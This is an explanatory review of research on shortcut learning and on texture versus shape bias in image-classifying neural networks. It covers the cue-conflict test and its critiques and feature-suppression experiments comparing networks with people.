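A cue can be strong, common or simple without being a reliable guide to the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore separate a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. When one cue is more available but less predictive than another, they call it the "shortcut" and the other the "core" cue. A shortcut in this sense need not fail when conditions change.

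They generated data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a label $y$, either 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core cue, drawn from

$$\begin{pmatrix}z_s\\z_c\end{pmatrix}\Big|\,y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}y\mu_s\\y\mu_c\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\\sigma_{sc}&1\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The cue values $z_s$ and $z_c$ both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ determine how far apart the classes are, and $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between the cues within a class. The best guess of the label from one cue alone is that cue's sign, so the cue's predictivity is $\rho_i=\Pr(y=\operatorname{sign}z_i)$. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

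The network receives a list of 100 numbers in place of the two hidden ones:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c .$$

Each $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1, and $\alpha_i$ is the cue's amplification. Raising $\alpha_i$ is like repeating a cue in many places or increasing its contrast. Hermann and colleagues can also nest a cue by passing it through a random network of $\eta_i$ layers before adding it to the input, so the classifier must undo more steps to recover it. Amplification doesn't change how well a cue predicts the label, and they intend nesting to change only how hard the cue is to recover.

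To measure which cue a trained network uses, they test it on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and calculate

$$\text{reliance}=\frac2n\left(\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

When the network's decisions $\hat y_i$ are coded as 1 and 0, reliance is 1 if the network uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the core cue, and 0 if it uses both equally. Some use of the shortcut may be correct, because it carries information about the label. Shortcut bias is therefore the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

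### An example with predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85

Let the core cue have a predictivity of 0.90, the shortcut 0.85, and the correlation between them be 0.6. For data of this kind, the best rule is a weighted sum whose weights come from multiplying the means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Apart from a common factor, the result is

$$\beta_c=\mu_c-0.6\,\mu_s\approx0.66,\qquad \beta_s=\mu_s-0.6\,\mu_c\approx0.27 .$$

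The core cue should therefore get about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, although it is right only five percentage points more often. The gap in weight is this large because the cues are correlated, so the core cue already contains much of the shortcut's information about the label.

The same formulas give the accuracy of other weightings on new data from the same source.

| Weight on core cue : weight on shortcut | Accuracy |
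|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 90.0% |
| 2.5 : 1 (best) | 90.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 90.2% |
| 1 : 2.5 | 88.7% |
| 0 : 1 | 85.0% |

A network that reversed the best weights would lose only two points of accuracy, so the mistake would barely show in an ordinary accuracy test. The choice of weights matters when the cues disagree. For an example with $z_c=1$ and $z_s=-1.5$, the best rule gives a score of 0.26 and the label 1, while equal weights give −0.5 and the label −1.

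If we amplify the shortcut 64 times more than the core cue, the information and the best rule for $z_c$ and $z_s$ stay the same, but the best weight on the shortcut direction in the network's input is now about 158 times smaller than the weight on the core direction. Gradient descent nevertheless starts by increasing the shortcut's weight faster than the core cue's. In a linear classifier, $\alpha_i$ scales both the gradient for a cue's weight and the effect of that weight on the score, so the shortcut's contribution to the score initially grows roughly 4,000 times as fast as it would without the amplification.

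Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks with eight layers of 128 units on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more amplified one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. A linear classifier can overcome a bias toward the more amplified cue if it trains long enough, because its loss is lowest at the best rule, but the nonlinear networks did not fully overcome it.

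Combining a 0.85 shortcut with 64-fold amplification produced a clear bias. One trained network plotted in the paper has a shortcut bias of 0.53. By the paper's formula, the best rule in the example above has a reliance of about −0.67. A bias of 0.53 would raise that to about −0.14, which is close to using both cues equally.

### Depth, nonlinearity and the size of an object

When the shortcut's predictivity was fixed at 0.85 and its amplification at 64-fold, deeper networks had more shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues also found that when the cues were equally predictive, networks with rectifier or tanh units were more biased than linear ones. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce this bias. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues had the same amplitude, the networks favoured the one nested under fewer layers, though this result comes from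 only three runs.

One way to amplify a cue in an image is to make it cover more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in a 224 × 224-pixel image and used the colour of each as a cue. The square covered about 400 pixels, and the circle covered one to five times as many. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square's colour was the better predictor.

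Both cues in this experiment are colours, so the result does not depend on one being harder to compute. Area may matter partly because ResNet-18 averages each feature map at the end, which gives more influence to patterns that appear in more positions. The researchers suggest that size could explain why networks often use a large background instead of a smaller object. The same could apply to a texture that covers more of an image than the edges do, including in cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

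One test of how much networks rely on backgrounds used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. The bird predicted the label almost perfectly, with a predictivity of 0.99. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or making the background grey all made the network rely more on the bird. Adding noise to the background or blurring it had the same effect, including in a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet.

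These changes to the images keep the argument from being circular. If researchers inferred a cue's availability only from a network's excessive use of it, they could not then use availability to explain that use. Making the background smaller changes one suspected source of availability independently of the network's answers.

### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes a network's output on another:

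$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

In a network of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training, so we can split the network's output into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. With squared error, the part of the error belonging to pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues are therefore learned faster, which also explains spectral bias. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the error in its pattern has fallen by 99 per cent by the time the error in the other has fallen by 37 per cent.

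To find out which cue a network depends on more, Hermann and colleagues rescale one cue at a time and calculate how much the network's prediction function changes. For a two-layer linear network, the sensitivity to both cues is always the same, regardless of their amplification. For a two-layer network with rectifiers, the sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative:

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=5670\,\frac{(q_1q_2)^8\,(q_1^2-q_2^2)}{(q_1^2+q_2^2)^9}.$$

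Here $\zeta_i$ is the sensitivity to cue $i$, and $q_i=\alpha_i\mu_i$ is the cue's amplification multiplied by the mean that determines its predictivity. Only the difference $q_1^2-q_2^2$ can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger $q_i$. If two cues are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more amplified one. With predictivities of 0.90 for the core cue and 0.85 for the shortcut, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds 1.24 times that of the core cue.

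The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. A ninth-derivative term is multiplied by the ninth power of the change, which is one billionth for a 10 per cent rescaling. The proof also assumes a fully connected network of infinite width and replaces the exact kernel for rectifiers with a quadratic approximation.

Another assumption is that examples lie very close to the centre of their class. Taken literally, this would make both cues almost perfect predictors, unlike the cues in the experiments. The proof therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks. The experiments are better evidence, though they cover only some architectures and datasets.

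### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) question the assumption that examples lie close together in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study linear networks on data that forms clusters. Most examples belong to large clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few belong to small clusters where it does not. The eigenfunctions for the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

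Lim and colleagues also calculated what remains after training with squared error. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight in the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $V$ is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose one cluster has 95 per cent of the examples, another has 5 per cent, and both centres have length 1. If $V$ is 0.5, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. If $V$ is only 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98. The large cluster dominates only when the examples are spread out, which is the case that the earlier proof excluded. Lim and colleagues found the same dependence in a two-layer network with rectifiers.

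This is consistent with the finding that linear networks have no shortcut bias, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues count only a network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of an optimal classifier. The weights in the formula above are those of the best linear fit to the training data, so the shortcut's influence partly reflects how common it is in that data. If the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of training images, a weaker inductive bias is enough to produce a preference for the background.

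The analysis also weakens the explanation, proposed in earlier work, that shortcuts arise mainly because cross-entropy favours a large margin between the classes. Cross-entropy has this effect because larger scores can still lower the loss after every training example is classified correctly. When Lim and colleagues analysed a strong penalty on large scores, the linear network's weights approached the same proportions as under squared error, and those proportions still favoured the shortcut.

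Lim and colleagues then measured availability in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, by how closely a set of labels matched the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. Shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. However, they chose the shortcut labels after inspecting the trained network's test predictions, so the scores did not independently predict which cue it would use. The network's predictions also matched the two sets of labels almost equally often, 83 and 82 per cent of the time on Waterbirds. A simpler test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner is more convincing, because the shortcut's measured availability rose as they enlarged the patch.

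### What convolution contributes

Very little of this depends on convolution. The exclusive-or experiment, the generative model and the kernel proofs all use fully connected networks, and Shah and colleagues found the same bias in several architectures. Convolution matters because it helps determine which cues are available. For example, when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran their hidden-pattern experiment, the architecture affected whether a network used the pattern or the objects.

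Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, makes the stronger claim that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. His case study uses 28 × 28-pixel images of either a square filled with a grating or a circle filled with dots, at random sizes and positions, so shape and texture each predict the label perfectly. He trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer on 5,000 images without augmentation, ten times per condition.

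All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy fell sharply because the predictions followed the texture. The networks also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape. Unlike the test with swapped textures, this comparison is biased towards texture, because the texture-only images are textured from edge to edge and so contain more of that cue than the training images.

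The main difficulty for Kayyam's conclusion is that the fully connected network also did better with texture than with shape, even though it has no small filters, weight sharing or pooling. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the preference in this experiment. Texture may have been the more available cue for every network, because a grating differs from dots throughout the object, while a small square differs from a circle mainly at the corners.

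Kayyam found some evidence that architecture matters. With the data and loss unchanged, a convolutional network relied less on texture when its activations were sparse (few units responded at once). But this did not happen on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

Results on photographs also count against convolution as the main cause of texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that models that used self-attention instead of convolution had about the same texture bias as ordinary convolutional networks. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture and argue that they rely mainly on local shape.

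Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, the opposite of Kayyam's result, and the different images are a likely reason. Their method could test this by measuring how well untrained networks of each type separate gratings from dots (texture) and squares from circles (shape). If texture is already easier to decode in all of them, the choice of images would explain much of Kayyam's result. If it is easier only in the convolutional networks, Kayyam's architectural explanation would be stronger.

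## The cue-conflict test of texture against shape

Kayyam, like Hermann and Lampinen, trained his networks on artificial images, but the claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture rests mainly on networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested four of these networks, along with human volunteers, on cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

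### Why silhouettes and edge drawings were not decisive

Geirhos and colleagues first tried a simpler test, which was to remove the texture and check whether a network still recognised the object. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and made greyscale, silhouette and edge-drawing versions of each. They also collected 48 texture images. Those for animals were typically close-ups of fur or skin, and those for manufactured objects were filled with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side.

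Both people and networks recognised almost all the colour photographs, greyscale pictures and textures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on edge drawings. But as with sketches, the networks may have failed only because such images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore needed images that looked more like photographs and contained both shape and texture cues.

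### How style transfer makes the images

They made these images with style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches the object photograph in one respect and the texture image in another. A trained convolutional network provides both measurements. To keep the object's contours, the new image must produce similar activations to the photograph at each position. To copy the texture, it only has to match the texture image's Gram matrix, whose entries are

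$$G_{ij}=\sum_m F_{im}F_{jm},$$

where $F_{im}$ is the activation of feature map $i$ at position $m$. Each entry measures how strongly two feature maps respond in the same places. Suppose one map has the activations 2, 0, 1 at three positions and another has 1, 0, 3. Their entry is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. Shuffling the positions in the same way in both maps still gives 5, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

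Pairing each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories gives 256 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each combination, 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the scoring because the shape and texture came from the same category.

### The trials

The categories were five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). Ten people each classified all 1,280 images in 47 minutes.

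Each trial began with a square for participants to fix their eyes on, shown for 300 milliseconds. The image then appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. A noise pattern replaced it for 200 milliseconds, to limit further processing in the brain and allow a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons in a 4 × 4 grid. They were asked to choose the category they saw and told there was "no right or wrong answer".

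The networks classified the same images. Their outputs cover 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to assign these classes to the 16 categories. "Tabby cat", for example, counts as "cat".

Later papers describe the arithmetic differently. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* adds the probabilities of all the classes in a category, whereas *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) describes averaging them. The difference could change the network's answer, because ImageNet has far more classes of dog than of elephant. If a network gives two elephant classes a total probability of 0.25 and spreads 0.30 across the dog classes, adding gives "dog" and averaging gives "elephant".

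### Results for people and networks

The table gives shape answers as a share of all answers that matched either cue. Geirhos and colleagues originally ran three of the networks in the software library Caffe. They later published figures for versions of two of them in PyTorch, another library, and *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* quotes the PyTorch figures.

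| | Original result | PyTorch version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | – |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 25.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 9.2% |

People almost always followed the shape, but all four networks followed the texture more often than the shape. The individual percentages are less reliable than this pattern. For example, AlexNet seemed nearly balanced in the original experiment, but its PyTorch version was clearly biased towards texture.

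### What the shape-bias score leaves out

If $n_s$ is the number of images that a network classifies by shape and $n_t$ the number it classifies by texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the two parts of this score for another ResNet-50. Its shape match was 11.7 per cent and its texture match 48.4 per cent, so its shape bias was 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent. Out of 1,200 images, that is about 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers. The other 479 images, on which the network chose neither category, do not affect the score.

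*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary networks. The first has a shape match of 8 per cent and a texture match of 2 per cent, and the second has 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, although the second recognises ten times as many shapes.

The score can also rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. If the ResNet-50 gave the same number of shape answers but its texture match fell by half, to 24.2 per cent, its shape bias would rise from 19.5 to 32.6 per cent.

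A network that guessed at random among the 16 categories would match each cue 6.25 per cent of the time. Its expected shape bias would be 50 per cent, higher than that of any network in the original experiment. Damaging a texture-biased network can therefore make it seem more shape-biased. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as little as 2, the networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but their shape preference on the cue-conflict images increased, perhaps because their answers had become more random.

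Reporting shape match and texture match alongside the ratio would solve this problem. It would not solve any problems with the images themselves.

### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, while the object takes up only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture answers because convolutional networks combine local evidence from many positions.

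For example, suppose a network averages its evidence over the image. The elephant texture contributes 3 units of evidence for "elephant" wherever it appears, and the cat's contours contribute an average of 1.5 units for "cat" across the image. If the texture covers the whole image, "elephant" wins by 3 to 1.5. If it fills only the third of the image inside the cat's outline, its average falls to 1 and the same network classifies the image as "cat".

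Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this objection on an ordinary ResNet-50 by changing only the test images. They replaced the background with white, then tried other changes such as shrinking the object. The last two columns below are calculated from their shape-bias scores and the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

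| Test images | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

With a white background, the network gave about three times as many shape answers and fewer than half as many texture answers, so the increase in shape bias in this case was not just a result of losing texture answers. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the original background, the texture preference rose roughly linearly.

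However, besides removing texture, masking gives the object a crisp outline against white, which makes the shape easier to use. A landscape background produced a smaller increase, so part of the effect depends on the plain background.

Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects because halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. At half size, the network again gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers. At a quarter of the original size, it recognised fewer shapes than before, but the shape bias still rose slightly because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

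Some of the original shapes are also incomplete, such as a knife without its tip. Removing the images with these shapes raised the shape bias by 1.8 percentage points on the original backgrounds, but by 6.5 points on white ones.

In a separate experiment, Wolff and Wolff trained ResNet-18s on simple images that each contained two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. They then tested the networks on new combinations of features from different classes. The networks generally followed the feature that covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. This supports the explanation based on area, though ten simple features are a small sample of the shapes and textures in photographs.

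Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background in six equal steps, from the full texture to plain white, and measured preference differently. They gave a network three images: an anchor, one with the same shape but a different texture, and one with the same texture but a different shape. They then compared the network's activations just before its last layer. If the same-shape image produced activations closer to the anchor's than the same-texture image did, they counted a shape decision. Every trial produces a decision, so none are discarded.

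A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels made shape decisions in 2 per cent of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white one. All the other models also became more shape-biased on white backgrounds, where several, including vision transformers, reached 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they applied the original classification procedure to the models trained with labels, so the effect does not depend on comparing activations.

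ResNet-50s with random weights had a rather strong shape bias even though they had learned nothing about objects, which raises doubts about the comparison method. The image with the matching shape had the same outline in the same place as the anchor, so overlapping pixels may have made the models' activations for the two images similar. When Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions, the models' shape bias varied more but stayed above 50 per cent.

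They then tested unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures. When the shapes were placed at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50s no longer had a preference, while the trained one had a stronger shape bias than they did. Some models preferred texture when the shapes were large. So even without a textured background, a network's preference can depend on the size and familiarity of the objects.

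Textured backgrounds explain much of ResNet-50's low score, but not why people scored so differently. People chose the shape even when the texture covered the whole picture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have more difficulty than people separating an object from its background. If so, the original test measures this difficulty as well as a preference between cues.

### Textures that contain shapes

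Burgert and colleagues also object that the textures are not purely texture, because they keep colours and local shapes from their source images. For example, a boat covered in "chair texture" contains recognisable contours of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may have used those contours, which would be evidence of a preference for local shape.

This problem is especially serious for manufactured objects, because their texture images consist of many copies of the whole object. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that textures can contain local shapes, but still counted these answers as texture choices. Separate scores for animal textures, which contain fewer object contours, would show how much this affects the results.

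Kim and colleagues tested statistically for such mixing. If style transfer preserves an object's shape, the categories that networks recognise best by shape in stylised images should also be the ones they recognise best in silhouettes and edge drawings. The relationship held mainly for edge drawings, which suggests that stylised images preserve local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the texture categories was also related to accuracy on shape-only images, which the researchers interpret as shape leaking into the textures. This second result is weaker evidence, because some categories may be easier for networks to recognise in any kind of image.

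### Images that are hard to recognise

The test is a fair choice between two cues only if both are recognisable, and in some of the images one cue hides the other. Kim and colleagues cite a keyboard hidden by elephant texture and a bear hidden by clock texture. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Kim and colleagues measured how often convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised each cue. When all 1,000 classes were allowed as answers, the networks' average accuracy was 4 per cent for shape and 21 per cent for texture. With restricted labels, it was 20 per cent for shape and 30 per cent for texture.

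They also asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture category of individual images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the cue-conflict images, it was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 categories equally often, these values would mean that two people agreed about three quarters of the time on the shape and about a third of the time on the texture.

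Kim and colleagues also argue that restricting the labels exaggerates how well networks recognise the cues, because the networks' accuracies with full and restricted labels differ widely. Suppose a network's top answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so "rabbit" would be dropped and the network would be counted as having recognised a cat.

Restricting the labels seems to make the networks appear less biased towards texture, not more. The shape share calculated from the average accuracies rises from 16 per cent without the restriction (4 per cent accuracy for shape and 21 per cent for texture) to 40 per cent with it (20 and 30 per cent). These shares are ratios of averages, so they may differ from the average of the networks' own scores. The restriction also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people could choose only from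 the same 16 categories.

Poor recognition is a more serious problem for the conclusion that networks prefer texture. If a network cannot recognise a bear's shape under a clock texture, answering "clock" does not show a preference for texture. When Kim and colleagues tested shape and texture in separate, clearer images, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

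### Why people chose the shape

The icons on the choice screen may have encouraged shape answers because they were drawn like silhouettes. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that someone who recognised both the cat and the elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon matched the outline they had just seen. Burgert and colleagues make the same objection, and they used written category names in their own human study. That study did not include conflicting cues, so it does not measure how much the icons mattered. Repeating the original experiment with written names would measure this.

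To test the effect of the instructions, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the texture and click on the shape. The results were almost the same as with neutral instructions. Ten others had to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but still gave many more shape answers than the networks did. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, this second group identified the texture correctly only 14.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 6.25 per cent.

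These results make it unlikely that people chose shapes because they misunderstood a neutral instruction, but also suggest that people often could not identify the texture, which fits the low agreement that Kim and colleagues found. The human score of 95.9 per cent may therefore reflect what people could recognise as well as what they preferred.

### Whose textures are they?

People may find the textures hard to identify because a network's activations determine what style transfer copies. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that the method uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the networks under test. Style transfer grew out of a texture method that used VGG-19, and the closely related VGG-16 had the strongest texture bias in the original experiment. That would make sense if the images made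 texture easier to recognise for networks similar to VGG-19, but ResNet-50 has a different architecture and its texture bias was only a few points weaker.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such features capture human categories of texture. The study used 5,640 pictures that human annotators had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "woven" and "bumpy". For each of five layers in 12 convolutional networks, the researchers computed a Gram matrix for every picture and grouped the pictures into 47 clusters by the similarity of these matrices, without using the human labels.

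They then measured how much information a picture's cluster gives about its human class. Identifying one of 47 equally common classes takes $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5, bits of information. The best clusters provided about 2.7 bits, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely classes.

de Paolis and colleagues also compared these results with Brain-Score, a set of tests of how closely a network resembles the primate visual system in recognising objects. They found no significant correlation, so the networks that seemed more brain-like in recognising objects did not represent textures in a more human way. With only 12 networks, though, the comparison could have detected only a fairly strong relationship.

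The study did not use cue-conflict images, and its classes describe surfaces rather than objects. Another method might extract more information from the same Gram matrices than clustering did. The study still gives a reason to doubt that style transfer copies texture as people perceive it. An image can have a Gram matrix that matches elephant skin without looking much like elephant skin to a person.

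### The case for the test

To guard against some of these problems, Geirhos and colleagues used only object and texture images that all four networks had classified correctly. A texture answer therefore cannot mean that the network was unable to recognise the original cat. People also recognised almost all the source images. These checks were made before style transfer, so they do not guarantee that both cues are still recognisable afterwards.

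The test also gives people and networks the same pictures, so the difference between them is hard to attribute to different pictures. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for any particular score, because the same ResNet-50 weights can score 21 or 88 per cent depending on the background and the size of the object.

The preference for texture on the original images extends beyond four networks and beyond ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also found it in the deep ResNet-152, the wide DenseNet-121 and the very compact SqueezeNet. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a similar texture bias to one trained on ImageNet.

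Another set of conflict images used no style transfer. Each was a texture image cut to the outline of another object. Thirty-two people again favoured the shape, while the networks had a weaker texture bias than on the style-transfer images. The cut-out images avoid the textured background, but they also remove the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and the edges of its legs. The cut-out texture can also contain recognisable parts of another object. The result supports a difference between people and networks, but cannot separate the effect of removing the background from that of losing the inner contours.

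## Measuring each cue separately

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture point to different classes. The two cues rarely conflict in photographs, because a cat almost always has both the fur and the outline of a cat. A network's preference in a conflict is therefore different from how much it depends on each cue in ordinary photographs.

Suppose two networks each get 3 units of evidence for "cat" from the fur in a photo of a cat, and 1 unit for the strongest rival class from elsewhere in the picture. The outline adds 2 units for "cat" in the first network but only 0.5 in the second. If we replace the fur with elephant skin worth 3 units for "elephant", both networks classify the image as an elephant, so both favour texture over outline. If we smooth the fur away instead, the first network still classifies the image as a cat, by 2 units to 1, while the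 second gets it wrong, so only the second depends on texture.

Burgert and colleagues call this dependence feature reliance. They measure it by feature suppression, which means weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy falls. This method can miss a cue that the network uses. If the fur and the outline are each enough to identify the cat, removing either one does not lower accuracy. Burgert and colleagues therefore also suppressed two cues at a time. A ResNet-50 did best when only shape remained, less well when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained.

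Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used both kinds of test in *The Shape of Events*. They trained a network on ImageNet with guidance from another network that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. Their network gave more shape answers on cue-conflict images than an ordinary network did, and its accuracy fell more sharply when they shuffled pieces of the image. They describe the cue-conflict result only as a shift in preference, because it does not establish that the network relies less on texture in ordinary images.

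### How to suppress a cue

Burgert and colleagues disrupt shape by dividing an image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid has tiles about 75 pixels across, which can hold a whole ear or eye, so the researchers use this grid to suppress only global shape. A 6 × 6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels across and breaks up local shape as well. They suppress colour by converting the image to greyscale.

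For texture they use a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of a neighbour depends on its distance $d$ from the pixel and on the difference in colour $c$ between them:

$$w=e^{-d^2/2\sigma_d^2}\;e^{-c^2/2\sigma_c^2}.$$

The constants $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_c$ set how quickly the weight falls. A colour difference of $\sigma_c$ reduces a neighbour's weight to 61 per cent, and a difference of $3\sigma_c$ reduces it to 1 per cent. Hairs of similar colours therefore blend together, while the edge between a pale cat and a dark sofa stays sharp.

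Burgert and colleagues checked the transformations with four scores that compare an altered image with the original. Two measure texture, by comparing how much brightness varies within small windows and what share of the image's energy is at high frequencies. The other two measure shape, by checking how similar the edges are and how well changes in brightness line up. A score of 1 means the property is fully preserved.

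They used these scores to compare five smoothing filters on 800 ImageNet photographs. The bilateral filter had the best balance, removing a lot of high-frequency energy while preserving most edges. Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of their colour, removed more texture but also more of the edges. Median and box filters damaged the edges badly, and non-local means left more of the texture in place.

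### Networks and people

The main comparison used photographs from 16 everyday categories. The human trials were like those in the cue-conflict test, except that people chose from written category names and could click "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXt V2 and EfficientNet are newer convolutional networks, and CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match images with text.

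| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost 72 per cent of its accuracy when the tiles of a 6 × 6 grid were shuffled, but only 20 per cent when the filter smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues claim, mainly because of this difference, that such networks rely mostly on local shape.

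A modern training recipe raised the same architecture's relative accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28 to 62 per cent, close to the 64 per cent of an ordinary vision transformer. However, the recipe includes pasting patches of one image into another and erasing random rectangles, so the gain may come simply from training on broken-up pictures. EfficientNet scored only 24 per cent even though its training used 300 million additional images, so a large amount of data does not guarantee a high score.

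The scoring rule explains a small part of the results. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer only if the probabilities of all the classes in a category added up to more than 0.5. When they accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the standard ResNet-50's score after the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 28 to 36 per cent. Suppressing local shape still lowered scores more than suppressing any other cue.

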